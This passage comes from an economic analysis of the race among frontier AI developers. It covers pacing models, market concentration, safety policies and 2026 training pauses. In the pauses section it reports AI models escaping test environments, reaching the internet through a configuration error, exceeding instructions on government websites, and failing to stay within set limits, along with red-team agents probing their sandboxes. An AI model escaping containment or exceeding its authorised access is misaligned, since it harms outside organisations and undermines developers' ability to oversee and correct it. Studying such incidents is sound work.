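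Firms can also make the opposite mistake of waiting too long. Suppose tests catch only three quarters of unsafe products, both products have the same flaws, there is a 60% chance that they are unsafe, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. If both firms wait, each can expect to earn about 0.07. If one released its product now, it could expect 0.04 and its rival 0.16, since the rival would watch what happened and enter only if the product proved safe. Together they would earn 0.20 instead of 0.14, but neither wants to release first because it would earn less than if both waited.

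Better testing can therefore have mixed effects. When tests are poor, a firm learns much more by releasing its product, so an early release may do the two firms more good than harm, but with good tests it mostly takes business from a rival. Similar technology raises the reward for being first but also lets each firm learn more from the other's accident.

Waiting for a rival to experiment is a mistake only from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do great harm to other people, society usually does best when neither firm releases early. Their model assumes that withdrawing an unsafe product ends the harm, which would not be true of an irreversible catastrophe.

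### Knowing how capable a rival is

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know whether a rival has slowed down, but knowing how capable a rival is can have a different effect. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. It finds that when rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if those capabilities are far apart and cut more corners on safety if they are close.

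*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), shows how the balance depends on decisiveness. It adds luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which even the smallest lead always wins. A competitor that is *x* behind wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(*mx*)), where *m* measures decisiveness. Suppose *m* is 5 and dropping every precaution gains a competitor one point. A competitor half a point behind can raise its chance of winning from 8% to 50% by dropping half its precautions, but one that is two points behind has a chance of less than 1% even if it drops them all, so it has little reason to do so.

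A competitor that knows only its own capability cannot tell when it is hopelessly behind or safely ahead, so it keeps taking risks. In the draft's simulations, making capabilities public reduces the danger when a small lead does not reliably win the race, but increases it when a small lead nearly always wins, because close rivals then have so much to gain by cutting corners.

Inspectors might avoid some of this danger if they confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace but don't publish how capable its models are. Companies may still learn a lot about one another from the products they sell.

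### Which dangers the firms count

All these models have two competitors. Fudenberg and Koh say that the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* also applies to larger groups, as long as every firm immediately sees when another stops. Distrust makes cooperation harder to sustain in larger groups. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, a firm's chance of not being left racing against anyone is 90% with one rival but only 66% with four.

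The competitors also agree on how dangerous the technology is, whereas AI developers disagree. In the pacing example, suppose the true hazard is 8% but one firm believes it is 3%. That firm calculates that racing is worth at least 12.5 years of profit and pacing is worth 10, so it races. The more cautious firm can't prevent this by pacing, and may decide to race as well. Whether both firms pace therefore depends on the more optimistic one, and there is little evidence that could change its mind before a disaster happens.

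The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit. A developer that also cared who won might keep racing at a level of danger that would make a profit-seeker slow down. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models rival states. A state that is behind holds back a risky technology until it catches up, but this restraint depends on the rivals being only moderately hostile.

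Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they considered harm to society. In their model, a firm cares about a disaster only because it ends the firm's profits. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is 8% a year, but three out of four disasters would hurt other people and leave both firms in business. The firms then act as if the hazard were only 2%. That is below the 5% cutoff, so they race, and both expect to earn more than they would by pacing together.

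## The structure of the frontier AI industry

Whether real developers would slow down like the firms in these models depends partly on how many rivals they have, how long a lead lasts and how much it earns. Recent figures exist for all three, though several come from companies that have invested in the industry.

### How close the developers are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single capability score for each model. These are some of the scores it had published by June 2026, each with its range of uncertainty.

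| Developer | Country | Best model listed | Released (2026) | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 | 158–170 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 | 158–169 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 | 153–163 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 | 151–162 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 | 151–160 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 | 149–160 |
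| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 | 149–158 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively tied, because the gap between their scores was far smaller than the uncertainty. Google and Meta were six or seven points behind, or about five months of progress at the rate the best score had risen between August 2025 and April 2026, when it gained 11 points.

Leads have also become short. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has held the top score for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of lead from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. But a company can lead for longer than any of its models. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI had the best publicly available model for most of the period from August 2025 to June 2026, because it kept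 replacing its own top model with a better one.

The pressure to take risks increases when developers are this close in capability. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two equally capable developers have no lead to give up in order to be more careful.

### Who gets the money

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that companies were spending $177 billion a year to use AI by September 2026. The frontier developers received 69% of it, up from 50% a year earlier. The table shows shares of one part of that market, in which companies pay to connect their own software to a model.

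| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. Menlo's market-share figures give a score of roughly 2,800 in 2025 and 4,100 in 2026. American merger authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

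The index is no more reliable than the shares, which rest on a survey of nearly 400 American managers and leave out consumers. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) uses actual payments by a financial platform's business customers and shows a more even split. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. Inc. Russia points out that Ramp's 85,000 customers aren't typical of American business. Ramp also counts customers rather than dollars, so both sets of figures can be right.

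### Concentrated and contested at once

Frontier AI firms have been cutting prices even though the market is concentrated. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Ramp found that the average price of a given amount of text fell by 21% in October, though some of that drop may come from buyers moving to cheaper models.

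Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described similar rivalry two years earlier in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They noted that users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the higher-ranked one only about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer.

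Concentration measures show how sales are divided at one moment, but little about how easily sales shift between firms. Suppose two developers take turns having the better model, and whichever is ahead gets 90% of sales until the other overtakes it seven weeks later. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would stay at 8,200 all year, close to the level of a monopoly, yet both developers would be under constant pressure to improve their models. Economists call this competition for the market, and the leader has little of the "quiet life" that Hicks attributed to monopolists.

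The replacement effect is weak here too. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Disk drive makers could earn money from old drives for years, whereas an AI developer that delays its next model protects only a few months of good sales from its last one.

Cheap alternatives shorten the time a developer can keep its lead. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. It concluded in 2025 that a developer would find it hard to keep an advantage with a fixed level of capability. Still, most buyers who spend heavily want the best model. Menlo found that open models did 19% of the work but received 4% of the money. They cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), against $0.70 for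 closed models, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper's account of Menlo's findings.

### Getting in, and staying in

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that such spending had roughly tripled each year. If it kept tripling, a comparable model would have cost about $3.5 billion in 2026. Running a trained model costs far less than training one, so a developer with many customers can spread the training cost over more of them than a newcomer can.

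Rising costs reduce the number of developers a market can support, unless the market grows as fast. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year, developers have half of that left after running costs, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support five developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while the market doubles, it can support three. If the cost triples while the market grows fivefold, it can support eight. Menlo's estimate of spending by companies grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026, so recent growth in demand may well have outpaced costs. The leaders' rising share is therefore probably due more to buyers' preference for the best models than to rising costs.

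xAI, now SpaceXAI, shows that a rich newcomer can still enter the industry. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-ranked models. Less wealthy firms have given up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in a $650 million deal, and Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part in this and two similar deals. Easy entry for the very rich keeps the leaders under pressure even when few firms remain. Such a newcomer also brings its own computing power, as entrants do in Gan's model.

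All of these companies depend on far fewer suppliers. A February 2024 estimate put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98%, though Google also designs its own AI chips. Anthropic told investors that most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC, according to *Anthropic IPO* in the Financial Express. The scarcity of chips limits the number of developers, but a supplier that sells to all of them also helps those that are behind to catch up.

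Some suppliers are also rivals. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing power and resell its models, but they also develop their own. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic, for example, its stake would lose 10 cents for every dollar of profit Google took from Anthropic, which would slightly weaken its motive to compete. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power by 2029. The deal gives SpaceXAI both an interest in Anthropic's growth and money to compete against it.

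### Whether a lead could become permanent

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the early internet platforms, where years of fierce rivalry often ended with one or two firms earning monopoly profits. Economies of scale could have the same effect in AI. Network effects are much weaker in AI, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when others join. Conversations with users provide some training data, but they aren't the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra cite work by Joshua Gans showing that followers can even benefit if each extra batch of data adds much less than the last.

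Customers' reluctance to switch also protects a leader. Choi and colleagues expect this reluctance to grow as AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, learn each user's habits and preferences. For now, many businesses can switch easily because they already pay more than one developer. In Ramp's data, 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI in October. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those paying for AI, paid both. Ramp also found that 1% of its businesses, about 850 firms, provide 80% of the revenue the two developers earn from Ramp's businesses. Many of these firms are technology companies that can readily compare models.

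The most worrying possibility is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, in which a developer with better AI can use it to speed up its own research, build the next model sooner and pull further ahead. A leader whose research goes 10% faster than its rival's adds little more than a month to its lead each year, which would be hard to detect in Epoch AI's scores. If its research goes twice as fast, it adds a whole year. A lead growing that quickly would be obvious in the scores, and the near tie in June 2026 suggests this had not happened by then.

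Developers are nevertheless planning for it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without such AI. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges this could make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work. A developer that believes the next lead might be permanent has a strong reason to race, even if every past lead was short.

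### Investors who expect growth

Pressure can also come from a firm's funders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, led to unusually detailed reporting on a frontier developer's finances. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. By the end of September it had commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power. Spread evenly over ten years, these would come to almost $90 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Some of the contracts can be cancelled, but Yeni Şafak counted at least $417 billion that Anthropic must pay regardless of how its business performs.

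NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's customers pay for what they use but many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash. Anthropic would face that pressure even if it had only one rival. But it isn't close to ruin. According to thezvi, it had $131 billion on hand, and most of its reported loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares, not from spending. Its founders keep control through a special class of share, so outside shareholders would find it hard to replace them for being too careful, though investors could still refuse to provide more money.

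Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, which should make it easier for them to wait. It is less clear whether a high valuation makes a developer more cautious. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion before the share sale, and a bank with that much to lose would have good reason to lend prudently. But much of Anthropic's value consists of future profits that it will earn only if it remains a leading developer.

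### Rivals abroad

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Alibaba's best model of May 2026 scored about the same as a Google model released six months earlier. Chinese developers receive 89% of what American companies spend on open models, though that is less than 4% of the companies' total spending on models.

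If the American developers merged into one or all stopped together, Chinese developers who kept up their pace would reach the American level in about half a year. They might take longer, since followers learn from leaders and Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips. A change in the structure of the American industry could therefore relieve the pressure only temporarily unless foreign rivals slowed down too.

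### Which game the structure suggests

Restraint is the least likely of the three games to describe the frontier AI industry. A developer that held back while its rivals continued would soon be selling an outdated model while still owing rent on its chips. Compulsion and matching differ in whether a developer would gain by going ahead while all the others held back.

For now, compulsion seems to describe the frontier AI industry better than matching does. Short leads point towards matching, since rivals would soon catch a developer that moved first, but the typical lead of seven weeks is measured among developers that are all racing. A developer that had held back would need to build the missing capability, and it might learn that it had fallen behind only when a rival released a new model. Meanwhile, the customers who spend most would be moving to that rival. Matching would also require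 each developer to trust all the others, and at least seven developers, in two countries, are within about eight months of one another.

In a market growing this quickly, a developer can fall behind its rivals for some time without having to close, and can still have more customers than before. Google's share in Menlo's figures fell by more than half in a year, but if that part of the market grew as fast as the whole, Google's sales there still more than doubled.

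This interpretation would change most if a developer that had stopped could catch up and win back its customers within a few weeks. Going ahead alone would then earn a developer very little, and each would do best to match what the others did. If AI research instead began to widen the leader's advantage, a developer that stopped could lose its place for good.

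## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

If competition compels frontier AI developers to take risks, a developer will hold back only briefly, or only when it loses little by doing so. If firms still have room to choose, some developers will stay more careful than others and keep their place in the market. Klein and Leffler's account of reputation predicts that developers will hold back when a failure would hurt their customers or themselves, and take more risk when it would hurt only other people. We can begin to compare these predictions with what happened in 2025 and 2026, when developers rewrote their safety policies, paused training and kept finished models off the market.

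### Promises that depend on rivals

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange, take it to mean that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same.

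That preference fits both compulsion and matching, though Amodei's remark about enforcement points to compulsion. But an executive can make a statement like this without giving anything up. A pledge that applies only if every rival joins "never has to be kept", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* said of one that Anthropic had made by June.

Written policies are better evidence, because employees and outsiders can hold a company to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards a model needs once it becomes dangerously capable in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI may lower those safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and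 stay more protective than the other developer.

Suppose 100 criminals want to use AI for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, most of those 90 can switch to it. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent much less harm but cost as much as before. This resembles Polborn's model, in which the least careful player determines the risk for everyone.

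The reasoning is less convincing if several developers apply it in turn. Each may judge that its own change adds no meaningful risk, but together the changes could add a lot. A promise to stay more protective than a careless rival is also weak if that rival keeps getting more careless. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The clause shows only that OpenAI expected this pressure, since a company may never use an exception it writes for itself.

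GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise in February. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

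The new policy makes promises for three situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could make two years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, happen in one year. Anthropic does not promise to delay in the situation in the table's last row.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
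| Every rival with such a model can make that case | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A rival is close and can't make the case | No delay |

The compulsion argument is about that last situation. It could also be common, because the second promise applies only when there is strong evidence about every relevant rival, so one careless rival releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic retained its commitments about competitors when it revised the policy in July.

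In February, Anthropic, a leading developer, loosened its own rule and cited competition, almost exactly the reason Marx gave. Its explanation is less believable because it was using competition to justify escaping a restriction, as the silk manufacturers did in 1833. By November, Amodei was asking Congress to restrict the whole industry, a position closer to that of the Staffordshire potters.

Changes in testing are harder to interpret, because we can't tell how careful a review was from its length alone. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition could explain that, but OpenAI was also relying more on automated tests, which can shorten a review without making it worse. In 2024 Anthropic extended the time allowed between its full assessments from three months to six, and said that the shorter interval had left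 its teams too little time for thorough work.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Developers also held back in practice. The table lists the cases whose length is clearest.

| Developer | What it held back | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of a model in its Mythos class | About four months, February to June | Its safeguards against cyberattacks were not ready |
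| OpenAI | Part of its training | Two weeks in the summer, and longer for its largest planned run | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | To improve security and alignment |

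The first case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that competition forces firms to adopt risky technologies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described it in October in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had cited the company's huge computing contracts and changed safety promises as signs that it only wanted to win the race to superintelligence. According to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had trained its Mythos model by February but let only a few partners use it, to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Most of the harm from an earlier release would have fallen on organisations with vulnerable software, whether or not they were Anthropic's customers.

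Anthropic's four-month delay was more than twice as long as a model typically keeps the top score on Epoch AI's index. Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During the delay, OpenAI released the model that in June was level with Anthropic's best on that index. Anthropic's revenue might have grown faster without the delay, but it still grew quickly, and the company kept its place in the market.

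Anthropic could wait, however, because it was ahead. In its policy, it promises to delay in a similar situation, but only while its lead lasts. Both cases fit the argument that a firm has slack until its rivals catch up, but they are little evidence of what a developer would do if it were level with a careless rival.

OpenAI has paused training twice, both times after an incident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused some training in the summer and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI said that this pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

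Reports differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause in training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links it to a research model that used a configuration error to reach the internet. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report, links it to agents that exceeded their instructions on American government websites. In both accounts, the people at risk were outside the company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

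During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, but it must have trained the model beforehand, so the pause didn't help with the training. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's top score had been rising by about half a point every 11 days, far less than the uncertainty in any developer's score. If competition forces developers to take risks, their pauses should be brief, as this one was. However, OpenAI says it expects to need more pauses, and several short ones could add up to a substantial delay.

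In two other cases, developers held back releases. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably keep within the limits set for it in internal tests. Customers would have been among the first to suffer from such a model. OpenAI kept selling other models, and *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that by early December the company was offering its Astra models to more developers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg also said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. We can't tell from either case how many customers a rival gained.

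### What six weeks costs

Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei saying that no security incident had led to the delay. If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

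Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the earlier rate of progress, six weeks would add nearly two points on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic may lose less progress than that. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, which could slow it down for much longer than six weeks.

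Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, contrasts Anthropic's delay with the four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. The comparison shows that Google kept releasing models, but not that it gained customers from the delay. Starting a training run late reduces a developer's sales only from the date the finished model would have been released, which may be months away. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

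Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. The pause costs it sales in the near term, and TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reports that Amodei admitted to "costly delays" from holding back launches.

In most of these cases, customers or the developer would have suffered some of the harm. A thief who stole Anthropic's weights could use them against other people, but Anthropic would also lose its most valuable property. Cyberattacks also target companies that use AI. These cases therefore fit the prediction that developers hold back when they or their customers would suffer, but they don't rule out other motives.

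For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. This new waiting period is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow, which would endanger everyone. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The gap between the two periods is a rough sign of how much rivalry limits Anthropic's restraint, though Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen them.

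### Whether rivalry has made developers alike

Developers under competition may copy each other's precautions as well as each other's risks. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that two of its safety reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's policy helped shape its criteria for the dangers it tracks. By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had policies under which a rival's carelessness could affect their own precautions. Law may explain some of the resemblance, since GovAI notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

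Amodei thinks developers can compete to be more responsible. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and customers sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, a precaution can attract enough scarce researchers that the developer taking it needn't fall behind. thezvi objects that Anthropic must stay near the frontier to have this influence, and that doing so also pushes its rivals to go faster.

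OpenAI followed Anthropic in bringing in independent evaluators, but adopted a weaker version of the precaution. In September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it presented as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. But each evaluator gets only the access that OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

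OpenAI and Anthropic still differ in some ways. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI says it will halt development of a model that reaches the "critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic no longer makes an unconditional promise of that kind, but it publishes a risk report every three to six months, with a role for outside reviewers. OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents, whereas Anthropic says its autumn delay did not. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also turned away firms under Chinese control, giving up business that less scrupulous rivals could take.

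These differences show that competition hasn't forced the leading developers into identical behaviour. But the differences are recent, and the policies change often. Anthropic revised its own four times between April and July 2026. To show that firms still have a choice, the differences would have to last through several rounds of competition, including rounds in which the more careful developer is losing.

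Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported Amodei's call for pacing in September. These leaders have sacrificed little for it so far. But Google's autumn model releases don't prove that its support was insincere, because a developer could release new models and still be pacing if its safety work were keeping up.

### Why a company might pause

A company may pause because it cares about others, fears lawsuits, wants to fix a product that would disappoint customers, or hopes to look responsible. These motives would lead it to respond differently if the danger or the audience changed.

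Anthropic probably did delay something in its latest announced delay, though an obvious suspicion is that it wanted publicity. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading, and they rose about 7% that morning. However, index funds had to buy the shares the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was putting off a training run for more than a month. It listed the delay among the risks to its business, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But no outsider saw the original schedule, and the company alone will decide when its security is good enough to start the run.

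Fear of liability could explain OpenAI's pauses, since its agents had affected identifiable organisations that might sue. Concern for quality could also explain them, because an agent that ignores its limits is a bad product even when it harms no outsider. Anthropic's long wait over Mythos fits concern for others somewhat better, since much of the danger came from what criminals would do with the model. But Anthropic also had its own interests to protect, because its customers were among the possible victims and a major attack using its model would have damaged its reputation.

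A company's written estimates from before its decision would help separate these motives. Suppose a pause would cost the company £50 million in lost profit and prevent a 1% chance of an accident that does £20 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay £1 billion. The pause would reduce the company's expected liability by only £10 million, so fear of liability would not justify it, but it would save other people an expected £190 million. If managers had those figures and paused anyway, they were acting on something besides liability. If they expected to pay £10 billion instead, the pause would reduce expected liability by £100 million, more than the lost profit, and we could infer little about how much they cared about other people.

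Knowing how a company behaved when circumstances changed would also help explain why it delayed a release. A company that wanted publicity would have little reason to continue a pause nobody knew about. One that feared lawsuits would take less care to prevent harms that victims could never trace to it, and one concerned with quality would delay just as long for faults that posed no danger. If a company kept waiting after a rival had released a comparable model, care for others would be the best explanation, provided that its own release would still have added to the danger.

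To assess a pause, an outsider would need the planned dates, the conditions for restarting and the cost estimates, recorded in advance. The four evaluators now working with OpenAI might see some of this, but their first assessments cover how the models behave and whether the safeguards work. Apollo Research, one of the evaluators, may publish unfavourable findings. However, a finding based on conversations with employees needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof, and the reasons for a pause are often known only from such conversations.

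## Agreements, common rules and mergers as ways out

A developer that pauses alone can make the industry safer by adding less danger itself and by prompting its rivals to slow down. Economists' models differ on whether rivals would slow down.

### One developer slows down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to slower, safer development, its rivals should slow down too. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, this can leave every firm better off, including the one that committed. In Gan's model, the rivals sometimes speed up instead.

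When one of Gan's developers slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. That gives the rival more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a month's head start also adds more to a developer's chance of winning as that chance gets closer to 50%, which is a reason to speed up. If the developers start out level, caution wins when

*Π*/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

where *Π* is the prize, *B* is the business that every surviving developer keeps, and *N* is the number of developers. Two developers always meet this condition. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times *B*, and with four, more than eight times.

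Suppose one of four developers slows down, which raises each rival's chance of winning from 25% to 30%. If the prize is worth 3*B*, the contest's reward for finishing a month earlier rises from 2.41% to 2.49% of a rival's expected payoff, so the rival speeds up. If the prize is worth 12*B*, the reward falls from 4.22% to 4.11%, and the rival slows down.

The models probably disagree because they differ in what a firm can do besides race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms can move resources from speed to safety. A firm whose rival has slowed is more likely to reach AGI first, so it has more reason to make its own AI safe. Gan's model fixes each developer's safety budget and its share of the industry's hazard, which removes that reason for caution.

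Gan's main case has three developers and a prize of exactly 3*B*, so rivals respond to a large slowdown but not to a small one. If one developer cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule holding all three to 0.06% would lower it to 6%, so one developer acting alone achieves only 27% of the reduction that the rule would. A lone developer achieves a similar share with a milder cut to 10%, which lowers the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three make it.

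The 0.06% rule would stretch the race from 18 months to 69. Gan chose that pace because it maximises the developers' combined payoff. This payoff excludes the effects on customers, who would wait longer for better AI, and on people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would hurt. A voluntary pledge to keep to that pace would fail in his model, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sometimes keep such a pledge because they watch each other and respond, whereas Gan's firms choose one pace for the whole race.

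### When carmakers agreed to hold back

The Staffordshire potters thought no agreement among manufacturers could work. Carmakers have kept to agreements with each other for years, but they used them to hold back safer technology.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and fitting devices that reduce smog. In 1964 the companies said they couldn't fit exhaust controls to cars sold in California until the 1967 model year. The state then approved four devices from outside manufacturers, which triggered a legal requirement to fit exhaust controls. The carmakers found they could have their own ready for 1966. They settled the case in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing.

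The European case concerned diesel cars, which can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded from 2009 to 2014 over the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car could go between refills. They also assured one another they wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* puts the fines at about a billion dollars. Daimler wasn't fined because it had reported the others.

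The carmakers' agreement limited safety, whereas an agreement among AI developers to pace themselves would limit capability. But outsiders might struggle to tell whether a developer was holding back a dangerous capability or an expensive precaution. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned in Clubic that an agreement not to introduce safety measures could expose developers to charges of fixing quality. A safer agreement would set minimum precautions and leave each developer free to do more.

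### What competition law allows

The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, without considering the reasons for them. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise to develop AI more slowly could fall into the first group. Joint safety research is more likely to fall into the second if each company still sets its own timetable.

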